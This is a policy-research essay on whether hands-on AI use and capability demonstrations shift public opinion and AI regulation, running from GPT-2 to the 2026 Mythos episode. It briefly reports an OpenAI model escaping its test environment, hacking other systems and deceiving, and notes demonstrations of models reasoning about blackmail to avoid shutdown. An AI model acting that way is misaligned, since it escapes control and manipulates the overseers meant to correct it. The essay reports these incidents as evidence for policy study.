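That gap between oneself and everyone else can make a message fail. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each line. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the line "AI is making people dumber" did poorly in the first round. Participants who used AI did not think it was making them dumber, but they did worry about what it was doing to children.

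Users seem to have rejected this message because of personal experience. They had their own evidence about what AI did to their minds, and it outweighed the script, whether or not they were judging themselves correctly. They had no such evidence about children's minds or about extinction. Engagious replaced the line with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better and is a vaguer charge that is harder to check against one's own chats. If this holds more widely, everyday use of consumer AI makes people harder to persuade about the effects of that use but leaves them open to persuasion about frontier AI.

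The first script also cited warnings of catastrophic risks from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and used deception. The second script replaced the executives' warnings with a description of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed real to them.

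This is the best sign so far that news of a capability can change minds when a prediction does not, but it is far from proof. Engagious changed several parts of the script at once, including adding an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the change. The firm gives no sample size or scores and does not say who commissioned the work. It says it aimed to understand people's reactions to messages on AI risk, but it calls the optimistic script it also tested the "opposition" script, so the exercise was not neutral.

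In the first round, before anyone mentioned Hugging Face, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included two frontier safety rules, government testing of AI systems for risks and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. This is the most important result for the complacency claim, because if low perceived risk does not reduce support for such rules, the third link in the complacency chain does not hold. But the script argued for these policies, so participants may have been agreeing with what they had just heard. Conservatives also preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" in general, which pollsters ask about far more often.

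### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares audience members' survey answers before and after a public talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed the arguments and some objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after.

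On average, these people put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it. Most did not change their estimate. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, the average estimate rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

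The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of hearing a speaker in person and answering the same questions twice. Some people may have given the answer they thought was expected, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The audience was also unusual, since its average estimate started at about 50%, compared with 16% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The survey included no questions about rules, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

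The difference between newcomers and experts is still worth following up because it suggests that arguments about AI risk have the most effect on people who have not heard them before, and most voters have not. But attendees rated their prior familiarity only after the event, and the talk might have changed how much they thought they had known.

### Capability demonstrations

Advocates often think showing people what AI can do works better than telling them. CivAI, a non-profit founded in 2023, exists to do this through live software demonstrations. It has given more than 100 briefings to civil society groups and government bodies, on subjects including elections and biological risks. Visitors to its public online demonstrations can watch leading models reason about using blackmail to avoid being shut down, or see an AI write a phishing message.

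The evidence that such demonstrations work is anecdotal. At an event in Sacramento, CivAI showed legislative staff simulated phishing emails and compromising deepfakes. Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, called the demonstration a "wake-up call for policymakers", according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. But Lowenthal already sat on the privacy committee and had volunteered to let CivAI use his likeness. CivAI describes its briefings and press coverage but reports no measured effect on anyone's views.

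Norwegian researchers Hopsø and Svanæs designed a three-hour, hands-on workshop for lawmakers and piloted it with a group of young politicians. It taught the basic principles of AI, along with bias and ethics, so it was more like a class than a demonstration of dangerous capabilities.

Vivid material may affect officials. Researchers at Purdue University studied American state legislators in late 2021, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories mattered to the legislators as much as expert information did. A demonstration that features a legislator's own face is a kind of story, so it may have a similar effect.

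No published randomised trial appears to have compared support for frontier safety rules between people shown a capability demonstration and people shown nothing or something dull. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a June 2026 experiment with videos, measured support for regulation, but watching a video is not the same as using a system oneself. The untested belief that demonstrations build political will is central to the complacency claim, the learning claim and a good deal of advocacy.

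CivAI could test this inexpensively by asking a random half of each audience for their views on frontier safety rules just before a briefing and the other half just after it. Everyone would still see the demonstration, and nobody would have to answer the same question twice, which would avoid one of the problems at Harvard. If support were around 60%, detecting a ten-point difference would take about 380 people in each half. Eight respondents at each of CivAI's first 100 briefings would have been enough.

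## Policy history, 2019 to 2025: releases that impressed and releases that disappointed

Officials saw several real demonstrations of AI capability between 2019 and 2025. For each, we can ask what they saw and what they then changed in law or policy. By contrast, many officials took the release of GPT-5 as a sign of weakness.

### GPT-2 and the warning that seemed not to come true

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user typed. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and phishing messages at scale, or to impersonate others. Researchers got a much smaller model, and everyone else saw samples that OpenAI staff had picked by hand. The company admitted that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and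 that even on familiar subjects such as Brexit it produced reasonable text only about half the time.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, then the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. MIT Technology Review reported in August that the company had concluded this staged release was worth repeating. OpenAI had also urged governments to monitor AI's capabilities and social effects more systematically, but no government appears to have changed a law or policy because of GPT-2.

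Critics accused OpenAI of hype at the time, and people still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm when a company calls a new model dangerous. No study appears to have measured how much the episode hurt the credibility of later warnings among officials, but nine months without visible harm should not have hurt it much. Suppose an official thought the warning was equally likely to be sound or hype. A cautious release might have had, say, an 80% chance of passing without visible harm if the warning was sound, and a 100% chance if it was hype. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the warning was sound then falls from 50% to 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 44%.

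People may have lowered their opinion further once they could try GPT-2 and see its silly mistakes. But OpenAI's warning was partly about where the technology was heading, and within four years the same line of models led to ChatGPT. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later helped found Anthropic, which faced a similar choice over Claude Mythos.

### ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act

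The European Union's AI Act was already going through the legislative process when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The successive drafts make it possible to compare what lawmakers wanted before and after:

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission's proposal | None |
| May 2022 | Draft by the French presidency of the Council | A definition and proposed requirements |
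| December 2022 | Position of the Council, which represents national governments | Some requirements for high-risk systems, with the details left for later |
| June 2023 | European Parliament's position | Duties on developers, written into the law itself |
| November 2023 | Draft compromise | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for those with "systemic risk" |

The Commission had planned to regulate uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than the models behind them. That left a gap for models with thousands of possible uses. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute and others pointed this out in August 2021 and the Slovenian presidency raised the issue that November. Uuk works for the institute, which lobbied for the rules and has an interest in showing that it saw the problem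 early. But Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* supports his account, describing governments discussing a definition of general-purpose AI six months before ChatGPT's release.

The Council of the EU adopted its position (*Council of EU*, 2022) on 6 December 2022, almost certainly too soon after ChatGPT's release to have been influenced by it. Governments were still tentative. Under the position, some of the rules for high-risk systems would apply to general-purpose AI, but only after a consultation, an impact assessment and a further legal act to decide how.

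Six months later, Parliament wanted binding duties on developers of foundation models, which learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Inside Privacy called this perhaps the most significant change from earlier drafts. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023) sets out the compromise negotiators had reached by November 2023. The compromise presumed a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk would have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or attack. The final Act lowered the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵ operations. For models above it, the Act also required adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

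ChatGPT helped bring about the EU AI Act's frontier safety rules. According to Uuk, specialists already knew about the gap in the draft, and ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". This account is more accurate than that of Berkman Klein Center (2023), which presents ChatGPT's release as the moment when the gap became clear. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that few people outside the field had heard of general-purpose AI when the Commission wrote its proposal. ChatGPT therefore seems to have drawn more attention to an existing problem and strengthened the proposed solution, rather than giving lawmakers a new idea.

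ChatGPT is the best historical case for the learning claim. It was a consumer product with obvious faults, and lawmakers responded by regulating the models behind it. But its success also persuaded some governments that AI was valuable enough to protect from regulation. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on foundation models, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

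### A cloned voice in the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, opened a hearing on AI with a recording of what sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned it from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Blumenthal saying that the thought that stayed with him was that the recording could have endorsed Ukraine's surrender. He also predicted that people would one day look back on ChatGPT and GPT-4 as they do on the first clunky mobile phones. The learning claim relies on officials reasoning this way, from a product's present faults to what its successors will be able to do.

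In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) credited firsthand use of AI with bringing people into the policy debate. Altman had products to sell, but Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had no such interest and made a similar point. He said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". This is good evidence that ChatGPT put AI on the agenda, though public attention may have mattered more than senators' own use of the chatbot.

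The witnesses had experience with the same products but favored different policies. Altman suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain capability level. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and opposed regulating the technology itself. That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that included licensing, but Congress did not enact it. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, had warned at the hearing that the Senate's purpose was to slow things down.

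Two years later, Altman and other executives urged a different Senate committee to take a hands-off approach to AI, a shift that Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes as notable. Models had improved a great deal by then, and few people had more contact with the strongest ones than Altman. If such contact reliably built support for rules, his support should have grown. Commercial interest and a new administration more likely explain the change. Disappointment with GPT-5 cannot have caused it, because that model was released three months later.

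### What President Biden saw

President Biden had a lesson in AI in April 2023. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) reports that it included a demonstration of ChatGPT, AI-generated images of Biden and his dog Commander, and deepfake videos of the president. According to Quartz, his science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, later described his first prompts. Biden asked about a lawsuit between Delaware and New Jersey, then he and Prabhakar had ChatGPT explain it as if to a six-year-old and write a legal brief for a Supreme Court case.

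On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national security, to require leading developers to share safety test results with the government. It also told agencies to develop standards for testing models and guidance for labelling AI-generated content.

*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Reed mentioned fake images, bad poetry and software that could clone a voice from a three-second sample. The article reports that the prospect of such fakes led Biden to prioritise labels and watermarks. Public Radio East (2024) broadcast a recording of Biden joking about watching a deepfake of himself and wondering when he had said those things.

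These accounts link the demonstrations to the part of the order that dealt with the harm Biden had seen, but not to its frontier safety rule, which covered the reporting of safety tests. Nobody is reported to have shown him a model helping to make a weapon or break into a network. Biden also held months of meetings with scientists, executives and campaigners. Barack Obama, who advised on the order, raised the national security risks of AI with industry leaders. Reed suggested that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given Biden more to worry about.

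The administration was interested in AI before the demonstrations. The White House science office had published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, before ChatGPT. Almost everything known about Biden's reaction to the demonstrations comes from aides, who had reason to describe a curious and engaged president. The most plausible reading is that the demonstrations made him want to act faster, particularly against deepfakes. An executive order let him act without waiting for Congress, but a later president could revoke it, and President Trump did so on his first day in office in January 2025.

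### GPT-5's launch and the progress it hid

GPT-5 is the best test of the complacency claim because expectations were high and many people in politics thought it failed to meet them. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August. According to Fortune (2025), this was later than many in the industry had expected. By the end of August, Altman was calling "AGI" an unhelpful term.

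Some of the disappointment with GPT-5 had little to do with its abilities. Users complained that it was colder than GPT-4o, the model it replaced, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* that Altman said the company had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. The public was judging a product OpenAI had designed to be cheap enough for hundreds of millions of people.

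The router, the software that chose which model answered each question, was also faulty. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, said that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst (quoted in Willison, 2025). People who got the weak version had no easy way to know it.

Measured progress had not stalled. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Earlier in 2025 it had found that this length doubled about every seven months. On that trend, over *t* months it grows by a factor of

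2^(*t* ÷ 7).

The trend implied that GPT-5 could complete tasks about one and a half times as long as o3, OpenAI's previous leading model, which came out about four months earlier, and almost 18 times as long as GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. The same steady trend looks dull or dramatic depending on the earlier model used for comparison, and the name GPT-5 encouraged people who had already got used to o3 to compare the new model with GPT-4.

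GPT-5's result fell almost exactly on METR's trend, as Transformer pointed out at the time. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was also on trend at 2 hours 42 minutes, though the plausible range ran from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

A reasonable person could still have become less worried about very rapid progress. METR's own researchers found that agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could use without repairs. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) pushed back its forecast for the full automation of AI research because the unusually fast progress its author had thought quite possible in 2025 had not appeared. That update was measured, but the popular conclusion that AI was nearing its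 limits was wrong.

It nevertheless spread quickly in Washington. Zvi, in *GPT-5*, quotes Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy and found that many people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a "failure". Kasten added that workplace rules prevent some people from using a particular model at work, and that at home they stick with whichever one they tried first. The complacency claim requires people in or near government, with little experience of the strongest AI, to draw conclusions from talk about a consumer product. Kasten's account is anecdotal, but it describes this happening.

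### David Sacks's argument

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote on the social network X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He meant predictions that one model would improve itself so rapidly that it left every rival behind and became a superintelligence. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the post under the title *David Sacks is correct*.

David Sacks argued that the opposite had happened. He said the leading models scored about the same on tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. He thought competition among five American companies at the frontier would prevent any one of them from gaining too much power. He also said AI still needed people to set its goals, supply context and check its work, and concluded that predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks"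 scenario* also reported his caveat that the race was dynamic and this could change.

Sacks praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance", but his main point was how evenly the best capabilities were spread across companies. This was a fair objection to anyone who had confidently expected a single runaway leader, since none was visible in August 2025.

But it was a poor argument against frontier safety rules, because many of them do not depend on that scenario. If five companies can each build a model that helps criminals break into computer networks, competition among them does not remove the danger. Sacks also said that openly available models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. If so, dangerous capabilities would reach more people soon after they appeared at the frontier, which is a reason to test for them early. His point that AI needed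 constant human direction was stronger, but it applied to the AI of 2025 and was not evidence of how long the need would last.

Tyler Cowen, who endorsed the post on Marginal Revolution, was "quite pleased with GPT-5" and still thought it counted against extreme scenarios, so reaching Sacks's conclusion did not require disappointment with the model. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further than Sacks, saying that imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025) disputes this. Krishnan's comment is closer to what the complacency claim predicts, because he treats recent evidence as settling what AI will be able to do.

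### Did political will fall?

If GPT-5 had weakened political will, bills that were pending in August 2025 should have stalled, and attempts to block state AI laws should have gained ground. The main measures fared as follows:

| Measure | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Under debate | Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September |
| New York's RAISE Act | The legislature passed it in June | Governor Hochul signed it in December, on weaker terms |
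| A federal law to override state AI rules | The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July by 99 votes to 1 | Congress left it out of a defence bill in December |
| Presidential action against state AI laws | Trump called for a single national framework in July | Trump signed an executive order in December |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It became law less than eight weeks after GPT-5's launch, when claims that AI progress had stalled were still recent. The companies that lobbied against such rules in August do not seem to have relied on those claims either. Transformer reports that OpenAI suggested to Newsom that California treat the company as complying with state law because it had signed the EU's code of practice and other agreements. That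 argument was about duplicated rules, and OpenAI could have made it however well GPT-5 performed.

Newsom's record further weakens the complacency claim. In September 2024, less than three weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. In 2025, after GPT-5 disappointed people, he signed SB 53, a less strict frontier safety law. The contents of the bills explain his decisions better than the quality of the models does. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits for severe harm, while SB 53 mostly requires them to be open about what they do. Newsom had also convened a group of experts after the veto, and SB 53 drew on their report, which came out two months before GPT-5.

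The RAISE Act is a less clear case. Legislators had voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul secured amendments that removed this ban, cut the maximum fines and brought the law closer to California's. The final law kept a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Industry lobbying and the wish for a common standard are more obvious explanations for the amendments than reduced political will. Companies had also released stronger models by December, such as Google's Gemini 3, so GPT-5 was no longer the latest evidence about AI progress.

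Congress declined to override state laws both before and after GPT-5's launch. Trump's December order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that kept burdensome ones. The order was a serious setback for supporters of state rules, but Trump had announced its goal before the launch. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act survived it.

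Public support did not fall after GPT-5 either. Judging by these decisions, the launch did not noticeably reduce state officials' willingness to regulate. Sacks was more receptive to the claim that progress had stalled, but he had no vote on legislation in California or New York.

### Who changed their mind?

Transformer feared that GPT-5 would give officials a false sense of security. That could only have happened to an official who was more worried before the release. Sacks is a poor example because he already criticized AI safety advocates and supported light regulation. In his post, he also warned that governments and companies could use "Trust & Safety" as a cover for censorship, a concern unrelated to any model's test scores.

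Zvi, who had worried that the launch of GPT-5 would mislead Washington, makes the same point about chips. The *Financial Times* had reported analysts' view that Washington was focusing on selling American chips and models abroad now that it no longer considered AGI a risk. GPT-5 gave officials a new talking point for this policy, but Zvi replies that "Causation doesn't run backwards in time" and that the administration had already chosen this course, for example in its deal to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates.

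A talking point can still make a policy easier to defend, and it can discourage undecided colleagues. Kasten's acquaintances may have been among them, but nobody appears to have recorded what they thought before August or what they did afterwards.

Among people who followed AI closely, beliefs about progress and support for rules were also only loosely related. Dean Ball, who left the White House in August 2025, insisted that AI had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He still favoured some federal limits on state laws, though he called it "complete insanity" to exempt companies from those laws because they had published a few safety documents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that expecting AGI in 15 years rather than six should make little difference to what people do now, because even the longer estimate leaves a serious chance that it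 arrives early. Someone who reasons this way can find a new model disappointing and still want the same rules.

### What these cases can and cannot prove

Case histories are most convincing when dated documents show a position before and after an event. The AI Act's drafts do this well because the Council's text records what governments would accept just before ChatGPT had any influence. Officials' later explanations are weaker evidence, since someone like Reed could truthfully remember that Biden was alarmed and still be wrong about how much the alarm affected the order.

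Timing can easily mislead, because companies release models so often. If major releases come at random, on average once every *m* months, the chance that at least one of them falls in the *w* months before an unrelated decision is

1 − e^(−*w* ÷ *m*).

If major AI releases came at random, averaging one every two months, about 63% of policy decisions would come within two months after a release by chance. A historian who knows the outcome can then pick the release that best seems to explain it. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 followed the release of an impressive model, but that timing doesn't show that strong AI makes governors reject safety rules.

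The GPT-5 launch is a better test than most of whether complacency affects legislation. The disappointment was widely publicised, senior officials welcomed it and important bills were awaiting decisions, so any large and immediate effect should have appeared then. But SB 53 already had a sponsor, an expert report and months of negotiation behind it, and one bad product launch can't easily stop a bill at that stage. Complacency might do more harm earlier, when a legislator decides whether to write a bill or an agency decides whether to hire people who can test models. Decisions not to act leave few public records, so researchers would need to interview legislative staff about proposals they dropped in autumn 2025 and compare their answers with notes or drafts from before the launch.

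## Policy history, 2026: the Mythos model and Washington's change of course

The disappointment over GPT-5 had little effect on the rules under debate in 2025. But Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced eight months later, in April 2026, alarmed officials. Anthropic kept the model from the public, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 in 2019. Within three months the Trump administration, which had opposed regulating AI, was deciding who could use particular models. Hardly any voters could try Mythos, so its influence on policy did not depend on consumer AI.

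| Date in 2026 | Step | Force on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | White House framework for AI legislation | None |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos and limits access to it | None; the company's own choice |
| Early May | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to give the government early access to models | Voluntary |
| 2 June | Executive order on testing models before release | Voluntary |
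| 12 June | Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Binding on Anthropic until 30 June |
| Late June | White House asks OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6 | A request, which OpenAI followed |
| 29 September | Accord between the White House and six companies | Voluntary |
| 3 December | Deadlines for outside auditors and internal controls | Voluntary |

### The light-touch policy of March

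Officials in President Trump's second term had treated worries about AI safety as exaggerated. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That June, the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation.

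The framework that the White House published on 20 March 2026 took the same position. According to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026), David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote the framework, and it made 27 recommendations in four pages. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the framework's request that Congress override state laws that impose "undue burdens". The framework was not binding, and CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains that it only made recommendations to Congress and gave federal agencies no instructions.

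It called for agencies to have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and what they mean for national security, as GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* notes. That line looks more significant in hindsight because it shows that the administration had thought about the problem before Mythos, though it had not proposed that anyone test a model before release.

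### What Mythos showed, and to whom

Anthropic announced the model eighteen days later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance, and worked out how an attacker could exploit many of them.

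Anthropic opened Mythos to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix software flaws before other companies' models, or criminals using such models, could find them. The company also said it was discussing the model with American officials.

Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in financial leaders to discuss the threat to banks. On 17 April the administration met Dario Amodei. But GZERO Media reported around that time that CISA, the main civilian cybersecurity agency, still had no access to the model. Many of the officials who reacted in April must have relied on Anthropic's account of Mythos, or on a colleague's. By early May the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos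 to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, so some parts of the government could by then judge the model for themselves.

The officials had little reason to trust Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, and the two were fighting over the label in court. The administration could easily have dismissed Anthropic's warning as self-promotion. It took the warning seriously anyway, which suggests that the technical evidence mattered a good deal.

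### From talk of review to a voluntary order

By early May, the White House was considering a working group on AI oversight and perhaps a formal government review of new models, according to *The New York Times* as quoted by Platformer. The same week, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models early. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120.

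Officials disagreed on how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that officials then spent weeks negotiating an order under which companies could volunteer their strongest models for testing up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, phoned Trump to object, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Trump called off the signing while executives were on their way to the ceremony, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

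Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice, and that a later president could make the testing compulsory. The industry was divided, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the order.

Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June, twelve days after he put it off. Two officials told WIRED (*This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*) that senior aides had persuaded him the administration could not delay a framework indefinitely. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted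 partners.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes the cut from 90 days to 30 as one of only two notable changes from the May draft. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The May draft had no compulsory review for the lobbying to remove, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* confirms that both versions ruled out mandatory licensing.

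Supporters of frontier safety rules thought the order was too weak. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders welcoming Trump's admission that AI was a real threat, but complaining that a voluntary order did almost nothing about it. The White House played down the change, denying in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

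### Eighteen days of export controls

That denial was hard to maintain after 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards that the company had released to the public. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the ban covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

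On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the directive. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. In the same weeks the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it in stages.

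*The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026), an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes these events as an "ad hoc licensing regime" in which companies are free in theory to release what they like but in practice have to meet standards that officials devise in secret. The June order specifies only that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, and the Commerce Department was using its separate powers over exports, so the order contradicts this description less plainly than it seems to.

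### Did Mythos cause the change?

Rinehart thinks so, and quotes a national security contact who told him, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." The White House was already resisting wider access to Mythos and discussing a review of new models a month before 2 June, the date he gives for the first sign of the new policy.

Companies release models so often that the order's timing alone is weak evidence that a release prompted it. The evidence is stronger for the meeting with financial leaders. If major releases come every two months on average, the chance of one in the three days before the meeting is only about 5% by the formula given earlier. The meeting was also about Mythos, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

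Almost everything in the order concerns computer security. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. It also adopts the idea of giving trusted partners early access to a model, as Anthropic had done with Mythos. The order doesn't mention jobs, children or electricity bills, as it probably would have if it had grown out of anger about them.

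Tina Nguyen of The Verge attributes Washington's change of course to Mythos, new AI rules in other countries, and the departure of Sacks, according to a summary in The Week's *AI*. Foreign rules are the weakest explanation, because the EU had adopted its AI Act two years earlier and the White House had argued against such laws since then.

Sacks's departure is harder to dismiss as a cause. His term ended within days of the March framework and at almost the same time as the Mythos announcement, so the dates alone can't separate the effects of the two. But he kept much of his influence and helped to stop the order in May, though only for twelve days. His absence probably made the change easier, while Mythos gave other officials a reason to want it.

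Mythos did not change everyone's mind. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that in late June Sacks still argued that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Even without Mythos, another model would probably have caused similar alarm soon afterwards, since by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the British government.

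Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon could explain why the government treated the company so harshly. In May, the government was restricting access to Mythos but not applying the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The June request to OpenAI weakens this explanation, though Anthropic had received a legal order rather than a request.

### What Republican voters wanted

The order had public support, including from Trump's own side. In the week he was due to sign it, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters published a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. The day after he backed out, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of Republican voters in which 79% favoured government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The second question is easy to say yes to because its wording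 presents the threat as real.

A poll by the AI Policy Institute on 10 and 11 June asked about a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026) gives the results:

| Group | Support review before release |
|---|---|
| All likely voters | 68% |
| Democrats | 76% |
| Republicans | 64% |
| Independents | 63% |

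Both organisations campaign for AI safety, and the gap between 79% and 64% among Republicans shows how much the results depend on the question asked. Still, most Republicans favoured some kind of testing.

Public support for regulation cannot by itself explain the sudden change in policy, because it hardly moved over the spring. Three quarters of Americans already thought the government was doing too little about AI in March, when the White House published a framework that offered them very little. That support may explain why aides thought it unwise to delay the order indefinitely, and it meant that Trump risked little with voters by signing. Platformer and GZERO Media both argue that resentment of data centres and fear for jobs were putting the administration at odds with its base. These pressures were real, but they had been growing for months and would have been a reason for a different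 order.

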